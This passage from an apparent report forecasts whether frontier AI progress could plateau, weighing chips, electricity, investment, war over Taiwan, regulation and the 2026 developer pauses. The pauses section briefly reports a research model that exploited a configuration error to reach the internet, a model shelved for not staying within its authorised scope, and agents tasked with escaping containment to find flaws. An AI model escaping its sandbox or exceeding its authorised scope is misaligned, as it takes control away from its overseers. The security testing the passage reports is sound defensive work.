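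In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. They found that the driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo was assessing its own cars, though the differences are large. The distance is too short to settle whether the cars also prevent deaths. American traffic kills about 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average less than one death over that distance.

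A few years without visible deployment are weak evidence that a physical skill has stopped improving, especially when a service can't open until its error rate is very low. An observer in 2019 could easily have concluded that driverless taxis had reached a plateau, but once Waymo's cars were reliable enough, the service was able to grow fivefold in a year.

Household robots may not progress the way self-driving cars did. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to handle objects that vary widely in shape and softness. Waymo could also start in a few carefully mapped areas, while every home has a different layout. However, a slow robot arm is much less dangerous than a car at full speed, so customers may accept more mistakes from it.

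### Whether a plateau requires robots to stall

Hobbs and colleagues give AI 2 out of 5 for both physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, based on the systems of late 2024. They write that robots can do some narrow, structured work but have limited dexterity and adapt slowly when conditions change. Most experts they consulted expected physical skills to improve more slowly than language and reasoning, because data is scarce and a model's knowledge is hard to connect to the physical world. They still considered fast progress plausible.

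For humanoids, the appliedAI Institute adds rough thresholds to its criterion of a persistent gap between laboratory and production.

| | Plateau | Continued pace | Accelerated pace | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots a year | No number; controlled industrial settings only | Over 50,000 by 2028 | Over 100,000 | 10,000 to 15,000 in 2025 |
| Price | Above $50,000 | $20,000 to $30,000 | Below $20,000 by 2028 | $30,000 to $150,000 in 2026 |

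By these criteria, robotics is between a plateau and continued progress. Some robots already cost less than $50,000, and a few work on real production lines, but nearly all of that work takes place in controlled settings. The thresholds measure price and sales more than ability. If a manufacturer halved the price of a robot without improving what it can do, the institute's signals would still improve.

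Whether a plateau requires robotics to stall depends on what "plateau" refers to. This report uses it for frontier models, so the definition can leave robots out, because language models hardly depend on them. In "Digital-Only AI", a scenario from Hobbs and colleagues, five of the nine indicators reach 4 by 2030 while both robotics indicators stay at 2. They class the scenario as a variant of continued progress, and few people would call it a plateau.

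Robots could also improve while frontier models did not. π0.7 builds on a 4-billion-parameter model, far smaller than frontier models, and its developers designed it to cope with delays of up to about a quarter of a second. A control model has to be fast, which limits how much a larger one would help. Developers could keep adding recordings, sensors and practice for years without a better language model. They would eventually miss some gains, since web knowledge helped π0.5 recognise unfamiliar objects and choose its next step.

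Under a broader definition, that progress would count against a plateau. A robot that can tidy a kitchen it has never seen has gained an ability, which is more than wider adoption of existing AI. Both the OECD paper's "Progress Stalls" scenario and the appliedAI Institute's plateau include a stall in robotics. Adding a condition can only lower the probability of a plateau or leave it unchanged, so the institute's 5% figure may be low partly because its definition includes robots.

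## Chips, electricity and investment

Three of the four drivers, all except robotics, need large numbers of chips. A shortage of chips, or of the electricity and money to use them, could therefore slow all three at once. The slowdown would be smaller if better methods could make up for some of the missing hardware.

### How a shortage would slow progress

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold. Suppose training runs then stopped growing while methods kept improving at the same rate. Effective compute would only triple each year. Each tenfold increase in compute tends to bring a similar gain in capability, so the comparison has to use logarithms:

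ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 41%

Capability would keep growing at 41% of its earlier pace. The current pace is 14 to 15 ECI points a year, so the slower rate would add about 18 points in three years, close to the 20 points in the earlier example of a slowdown.

But researchers also need compute to find better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume at first that compute for experiments is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. If compute stopped growing, the 41% would then eventually fall to zero. They also give a less extreme version that includes research staff:

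g_A = 0.95 × (0.33 × g_E + 0.67 × g_L)

Here g_A, g_E and g_L are the long-run growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, experiment compute and staff, each given as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so g_L is 0.47. Efficiency grows 2.2-fold a year if compute grows fivefold a year, but only 1.35-fold if compute stays constant, which reduces overall progress to 12% of its earlier pace.

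The fall would be gradual, because developers would still have as many chips for experiments as before and ideas would only slowly get harder to find. The table uses an assumed value of 1 for β, which sets how fast ideas get harder to find.

| When compute stops growing | Average pace in the first three years | Pace in the long run | ECI gain in the first three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency keeps tripling each year | 41% | 41% | About 18 points |
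| Efficiency depends on experiments and staff, and staff keeps growing | 22% | 12% | About 10 points |
| Efficiency depends on experiments and staff, and staff stops growing too | 17% | 0% | About 7 points |

For the gain to stay below 5 points, the earlier threshold for a plateau, effective compute could grow only about 2.5-fold in three years. At the recent pace it would grow more than 3,000-fold. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys rises by about 30% a year. At that rate, a developer with a constant budget could use 2.2 times as much compute after three years, which is close to that limit even without better methods. A plateau would therefore require spending to fall for a sustained period or the discovery of better methods to stop almost completely.

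Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include models of several sizes trained with much the same methods. Ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, though the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models. Their model also implies that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. This prediction has held up less well, because horizons have grown faster since 2024 but compute growth hasn't sped up to match. Reasoning training probably explains much of the difference, so a new method can speed up progress for a while, even if compute matters more over longer periods.

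### What looked feasible by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Largest run, in FLOP | Assumed supply |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) |
| Electricity across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 GW |
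| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | The equivalent of 20 million to 400 million Nvidia H100 chips |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens |
| Delays within the calculation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Chips and networks like those of 2024 |

The last constraint exists because a model's layers have to run one after another, and each step takes a minimum amount of time. So beyond a certain point, adding chips doesn't make training faster.

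Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of 2030, with electricity the tightest constraint and chips the next. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the feasible level by the end of 2030 would take growth of about threefold a year, down from fivefold. If efficiency also tripled each year, progress would run at 81% of its earlier pace, so Epoch AI's central estimate allows for a mild slowdown but nothing close to a plateau.

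These are estimates of what developers could do if someone paid for it. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again found that the trend could continue to 2030 and gave the most credible reasons why progress might depart from it. Progress could fall below the trend if investors lost confidence, governments regulated tightly, or chips or electricity ran short. It could also rise above the trend if research were automated.

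### Chips and memory

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the supply of AI chips grew much faster than TSMC's factories because AI chips took over capacity that had mostly served mobile phones. AI chips now use about half of the most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines to print circuit patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that the most advanced chips require.

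80,000 Hours thinks ASML may be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also became 30% more efficient a year, total computing power would grow by about 56% a year. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled every year, progress that recently took two years would take three and a half. It would take more than five if better methods depend on experiments and staff, as in the formula above.

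Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed from its peak. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of the Google-designed chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026. That is more than a third of what 80,000 Hours says TSMC invested over the last five years.

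Training runs have grown faster than the chip supply partly because they have become longer. Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months. Beyond that length, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods. Runs have also used a rising share of the world's AI chips, but in 2025 a frontier run occupied only about 2.5%. If runs kept growing fivefold a year without getting longer, while the chip supply grew 2.5-fold, that share would double every year and reach 40% after four years. Training compute can therefore outgrow the chip supply for a few more years, but not indefinitely.

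Memory is another possible limit, since AI chips need large amounts of it nearby to hold a model's parameters. In 2024 Epoch AI named high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, as the main constraints on AI chip production. *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, a blog post by Alderson, reports that the price of one common type of ordinary computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson expects the shortage to ease when new factories open in 2028. This is one blogger's reading of a volatile market, and we can't tell from a price rise how many fewer AI chips were made.

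Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI has estimated that training, experiments and inference each use about a third of AI's electricity. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer short of chips could serve its customers first and postpone experiments, which would slow research even if the number of chips kept growing.

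### Electricity and construction time

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a large training run in 2030 by scaling up from Llama 3.1, which used 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler number formats to halve the energy needed, and training to last three times as long. Power demand would then rise about 200-fold, to roughly 6 GW. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes a separate Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion.

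Epoch AI lists a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 GW and $35 billion. A 6 GW run would need more than five such sites. Developers can spread a run across several locations, as Google probably did for Gemini Ultra. In 2024 Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the best-supplied American developer could combine about 8 GW this way.

Construction has kept up so far. The computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 GW. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's power consumption at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's.

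80,000 Hours estimates that at current sales AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40% or more. New supply also has to reach the data centres. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300 megawatts, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs. However, electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the usual price, and new gas or solar plants can be ready three to five years after a decision to build them. An electricity shortage is therefore more likely to delay growth than to end it.

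Larger computing projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning and use. A developer can rent a small cluster almost immediately and buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Investors prefer to see the returns from one step before they pay for the next, so longer projects slow the growth of compute. On the mid-2025 trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer projects to delay this to about 2035.

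This slowdown hasn't yet appeared in developers' spending. Epoch AI based its projection on growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but in November 2026 it reported that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Some projects also finish much faster than usual, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which took 122 days. But the argument is mostly about projects larger than any developers have completed, so the evidence against it is still limited.

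### Paying for larger models

The compute cost of training a frontier model has risen two- to threefold each year. This cost covers only the part of the chips' working life that the training run uses. On current trends, this cost would reach billions of dollars per model by 2030, and the chips and buildings behind the largest models would cost hundreds of billions. 80,000 Hours thinks large technology companies can afford a $10 billion training run around 2028, since in 2024 Alphabet made a profit of $100 billion, Microsoft $88 billion and Meta $62 billion. Another hundredfold increase in compute after that would require trillions of dollars.

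Revenue has grown fast enough to make this look less implausible than it once did. 80,000 Hours puts the annualised revenue of frontier AI companies, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, at around $100 billion. It grew threefold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026. Even threefold annual growth would take it to about $8 trillion in four years, roughly a tenth of today's world economy. Sales on that scale would probably require AI that can do most of the work people do on computers. If AI remained an assistant, growth in both revenue and training budgets would have to slow well before then.

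Costs are also rising quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $115 billion more than it took in by the end of 2029. That forecast predates the revenue growth of 2026, but it shows how heavily OpenAI planned to rely on outside money.

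Most of the buildings and chips belong to larger companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out. In June 2026 it projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, use their savings or cut other spending, which would make them more dependent on lenders' confidence than one would expect from their profits.

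### If investors lost confidence

A fall in confidence would first stop deals and projects that haven't yet been paid for, such as new funding rounds, planned data centres and chip orders that can still be cancelled. Developers that spend more than they earn would have to make cuts quickly. Epoch AI describes a downturn in which developers reduce large training runs and concentrate on selling models with capabilities close to those of existing ones. Like large training runs, research experiments would be vulnerable because cancelling them doesn't immediately lose customers.

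Existing data centres would keep running, though, and companies would probably finish many of those near completion. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors would still want to rent out the chips, perhaps at much lower prices. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that plans and spending were already consistent with growth until 2028.

The more chips companies kept buying, the less the supply of compute would fall behind. When the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old. If yearly sales then stayed flat, the stock would still be 2.8 times as large after three years, before subtracting chips that wear out. If sales halved and stayed there, it would be 1.9 times as large. The stock would stop growing only if sales fell to the level needed to replace old chips.

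Even a deep cut in chip purchases would therefore slow progress rather than cause an immediate plateau, provided developers kept using a similar share of the chips for training and research. That share could fall, because a lender that takes over a data centre may prefer tenants with steady income to a developer planning a $10 billion experiment. However, 80,000 Hours argues that clusters large enough for such an experiment are nearly ready, and that xAI, Meta or Google would probably attempt one even if revenue stopped growing.

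A collapse could also damage the wider economy. Epoch AI cites an estimate that AI-related investment contributed about 1 percentage point to American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. If that investment disappeared, the resulting recession could reduce customers' spending on AI and make new projects harder to finance. However, demand for tokens is outgrowing supply, which is evidence against an imminent glut of data centres. That evidence is weaker if developers are selling tokens below cost, because some demand would disappear when prices rose.

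### Whether growth must slow around 2030

80,000 Hours argues that even without a crash, the inputs to AI progress can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. AI chips will soon use most of TSMC's advanced capacity, and training budgets will approach the limits of what companies can pay. The number of researchers can't keep multiplying either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and staff slowed dramatically, the amount of progress recently made in two years could take five to seven.

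Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+", after developers have used up the remaining easy gains from reinforcement learning. He had also said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies only a 49-fold increase, probably because Ord's figure also counts the error that no model can remove. Under either figure, compute must keep multiplying, which Ord argues nobody can sustain for long.

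Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of such a slowdown using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Their model predicts that agents will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth. These dates may be too late, since they extend a trend from before the recent acceleration in time horizons.

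The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would stay fast even if AI's share of the economy stopped rising. Better algorithms would still triple effective compute each year and better hardware would multiply it by another 1.4, so it would grow tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms improve just as fast when compute grows slowly. With the formula that includes experiments and staff, a tenfold increase would take about three years, which is still far from a plateau.

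Supply limits may also ease if AI earns enough. TSMC's $150 billion of investment over five years is small next to trillions of dollars in yearly revenue, so customers could pay for many more factories, though these would take time to build. Earlier predictions of a slowdown were premature. In 2022 CSET argued that the growth of computing power would slow and that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up for it fully, but training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. The physical limits are closer now, however, because AI already uses so much of the most advanced chip capacity.

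AI could also replace the missing researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, concludes that a fixed supply of chips may well not prevent software progress from accelerating once AI does the research. That depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which the available data can't settle. 80,000 Hours therefore describes the years from 2028 to 2032 as a race between automated research and the limits on inputs. If automation doesn't overcome those limits, 80,000 Hours estimates that two years' progress would take five to seven years. That implies a gain of roughly 12 to 17 ECI points over three years, well above the threshold for a plateau.

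## War, regulation and deliberate pauses

A war, a new law or a company's own decision could stop AI work within days and affect several of the four drivers at once, whereas shortages of chips, electricity or money would slow progress gradually. The appliedAI Institute regards an outside shock as the only plausible cause of a plateau. CFG similarly classes a Taiwan crisis, a global recession and a public backlash as upstream causes, which matter mostly because they change how far developers can scale up their models.

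If governments banned all frontier AI development for three years, capabilities would stay flat. That would count as a plateau, even though the cause would not be a technical limit on AI. If the supply of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year during the ban, the world would have nearly 16 times as much computing power when it ended. Progress could then be abrupt, whereas a technical limit would leave no delayed progress to catch up on.

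The halt would also have to be long. The frontier gains 14 to 15 ECI points a year, so it takes about four months to gain 5 points, the plateau threshold defined earlier. To stay below that threshold over three years, frontier development would have to stop for about 32 of the 36 months, or slow by an equivalent amount.

### A blockade or war over Taiwan

In 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, according to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona, so the share is probably somewhat lower now. But American AI depends on Taiwan for more than chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply chain partners there. AMD's competing system relies on several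 Taiwanese companies, and TSMC makes OpenAI's first in-house chip.

A blockade of Taiwan could close its chip factories without damaging them. The island imports nearly all its energy and stores only about two weeks' supply of natural gas, its largest source of electricity. Chips take months to make, package and build into servers, so deliveries would gradually stop over the following months as stocks ran out. Data centres elsewhere would keep running, and developers could finish the models they were already training, but new data centres would open partly empty.

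The best-known estimates, published by Bloomberg Economics in 2024, put the first-year cost of a war over Taiwan at about 10% of world output and that of a blockade at about 5%. The effect on AI compute can be estimated roughly from the age of the chips. About 60% of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old, so if factories outside Taiwan could supply a tenth of the past year's volume, they would add about 6% to the current stock each year. Failures of older chips could cancel out much of that. Over three years the stock would then hardly grow, instead of growing nearly 16-fold.

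If training compute also stopped growing, the frontier would still gain roughly 7 to 18 ECI points in three years, depending on how heavily the development of better methods relies on experiments. That would be a severe slowdown, but not quite a plateau. Developers could also use existing chips for larger training runs. A frontier run occupied about 2.5% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Even if that share has since doubled, a government that pooled 40% of all chips could carry out a run eight times as large. This would equal about 15 months of growth at the recent rate, though it would take chips away from customers and other research.

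War could also do more harm than a chip shortage alone. A deep recession would cut developers' revenue, and armed forces might take over data centres for other purposes. An ordinary chip shortage would affect robotics least, but a war would hurt it too, because about 70% of humanoid robots come from China and Western companies could lose access to Chinese parts. But CFG expects a Taiwan crisis to make a US-China AI arms race more likely, in which governments might pay for training runs that private investors no longer would.

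Replacing Taiwan's production would take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It is now investing $265 billion in the state, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). In 2025, when it planned to spend less, TSMC said that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. President Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new factories will make a meaningful difference soon enough, partly because of shortages of labour and water. TSMC is also considering factories in Texas, but analysts quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* say that nothing has been agreed.

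Samsung and Intel have advanced factories outside Taiwan, but customers would have to redesign chips made for TSMC's process, which typically takes a year or more. The factories also don't have enough spare capacity to replace TSMC. A Taiwan crisis could therefore hold back compute for three to five years, long enough to matter for a plateau. The danger will shrink as more factories open elsewhere, provided that packaging and server assembly move too.

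Trade disputes could do some of the same damage without a war. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips on 16 November 2026, and China threatened countermeasures. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chipmakers and electronics companies use these minerals, but they can find other suppliers or pay more, so a ban would do far less harm than the loss of TSMC.

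### What a law would have to restrict

A licensing system, in which developers need approval before they release a model, would cause a plateau only if regulators kept refusing approval. If every model waited six months for a licence, released models would always be about 7 ECI points behind where they would otherwise have been, but they would keep improving at the same rate.

A cap on training compute would slow progress more, though better methods would gradually undermine it. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, the frontier would still gain about 18 ECI points in three years, as in the earlier estimate for constant compute. To hold capabilities constant, regulators would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year or also restrict research into better methods.

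In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, proposed an international agreement to ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. The agreement would also restrict research that could make smaller runs more dangerous. It would stop almost all frontier training but leave many existing models in use.

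CFG defines a safety agreement more loosely. At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, would have to set binding limits on models above a certain threshold. The limits could exempt designated international companies. If those companies kept developing better models, the frontier would continue to advance under the agreement.

### What governments had done by November 2026

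No major government has adopted a law that would stop frontier development. The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But these orders apply to the European market, so an American developer could keep training a model at home and sell it elsewhere. The lost European revenue might make the developer more cautious without stopping it.

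The United States relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In early October, Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported.

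Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government's statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contains any limit on development. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

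The main result in Shenzhen was an agreement between Trump and Xi that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this would not affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also said they both considered at least minimal guardrails a good thing. When an interviewer asked what these would involve, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

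The talks could still matter later, because governments that already share testing methods and a way to report incidents could agree on limits faster after an accident. So far, though, governments have agreed to talk about AI but not to slow it down. The Government Office for Science expects global competition to continue until 2030.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their work in 2026 after security incidents involving their own AI models.

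| Developer | What stopped | When and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July; resumed one workload at a time |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
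| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, and cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators | Several weeks for the environments; announced 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |

The August pause was narrower than many headlines implied. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes it as a temporary slowdown in scaling, during which the company improved its security and monitoring. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

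The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. It stopped both the training and the internal use of frontier models for 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

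The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress everywhere, the frontier would have lost only about one ECI point. OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the model scored slightly above the existing trend.

The safeguards could have a more lasting effect than the pauses. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitored inference takes roughly 20% more compute. If all training also needed 20% more compute, fivefold annual growth in compute would make up for it in about six weeks. Delays to researchers' work are harder to measure and may matter more.

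Further pauses are likely, since more capable models are harder to contain. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI's two pauses took up about a third of the time between mid-July and 1 October. If every developer stopped all its frontier work for a third of the next three years, the frontier would still gain about 29 points.

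In late September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a release doesn't lower the frontier, because the model still exists and the company can learn from it. If developers regularly kept their best models private, a public index could level off while capabilities kept rising. By 19 November, less than two months later, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic and Google had also released new models, as Zvi reports.

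### One company or all of them

When one company pauses, the frontier stalls only until a competitor catches up. In November the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the same ECI score, so a long pause at either would have made little difference. If all American developers stopped, Chinese companies would need longer to catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that most observers measure America's lead in months, not years. Chinese developers might take longer than that to pass today's frontier, because they have fewer advanced chips and, according to their critics, learn partly from the outputs of American models. But an American halt would be unlikely to stall progress worldwide for three years.

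In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to do the same, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

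Pacing means controlling the speed of progress, so even full agreement might produce a slowdown rather than a plateau. The companies would also need a common measure of speed. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has suggested perplexity, and that in November it published its own figures and called on others to do the same. Perplexity would reveal a much stronger base model, but it could miss progress from reinforcement learning.

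### Public opposition and data centres

Public opinion could lead to restrictions that companies wouldn't choose. CFG defines a public backlash as more than 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese wanting to shut down AI progress completely, and expects this to make an end to scaling and an international agreement more likely. Opinion appears to be well short of that. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Many people who are concerned about AI would prefer regulation to a complete stop.

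Local opposition to data centres has had more direct effects. Residents object to noise, water use, higher electricity bills and AI itself. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the next three months. But opponents blocked only $18 billion of the first total, about half the cost of Amazon's site in New Carlisle, and delayed the rest.

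Developers blocked in one place can often build in another. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and much of the construction moved across the border to Johor in Malaysia. Even a nationwide ban on new sites would leave existing ones running, and their owners could replace old chips with more efficient ones. Local opposition is therefore more likely to raise the cost of compute and delay its arrival than to stop its growth everywhere. It could have a larger effect by persuading national politicians that voters want AI development to slow down.

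### What could make a halt last

Competition is the strongest reason to expect halts to be short. A company that pauses still has to pay for its data centres and may lose customers, staff and investors to its competitors. Governments face a similar problem because each fears that others will keep going. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which gives even people who take the risks seriously a reason to favour speed.

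A severe accident could change these incentives. If an AI system caused many deaths or shut down a power grid, governments could order data centres to stop within days, and companies might welcome rules that also bound their competitors. The effects could last for decades, but this is more likely if the industry is already struggling. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for construction between 1978, just before the accident at Three Mile Island, and 2012. Orders had already fallen before the accident because of rising costs and weak demand, and France still completed dozens of reactors in the 1980s. AI companies are in a stronger position than the American nuclear industry was, with revenue growing several-fold a year.

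Researchers have also paused work voluntarily. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Laboratories generally complied until a conference the next year replaced the moratorium with safety rules. However, the biologists had little money at stake and had to wait only a few months.

A verified agreement between the United States and China could last longer, because each country could check that the other was complying. Large training runs need tens of thousands of chips and enough electricity for a city, which makes them hard to hide. Only a few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could track where new ones go. Research into better methods is much harder to monitor, since a small team can develop many of them on ordinary-sized clusters. If that research continued, the compute needed for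 a dangerous model would keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for smaller data centres each year.

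## The probability that all drivers stall together

The main argument against a plateau is that all four drivers would have to stall within the same few years. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the drivers are linked.

### Why the links matter most

Some simple arithmetic shows this, using percentages that are illustrative, not estimates. Give each driver a 20% chance of stalling over the next three years. If the four are independent, the chance that they all stall is

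0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

or 0.16%, about one in 600. Leaving out robotics, which the frontier hardly depends on, raises the figure to 0.8%.

If the drivers' stalls aren't independent, the same four figures only limit the joint chance to between 0 and 20%. It can't exceed 20%, because every joint stall includes a stall in each driver. It would reach 20% if whatever stopped one driver always stopped the rest. It could be zero if, for example, money that left one field always went to another and kept it going.

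Now add a common cause, such as a war, with a 4% chance of stopping all four drivers at once. If it doesn't happen, each driver still has its own 20% chance of stalling:

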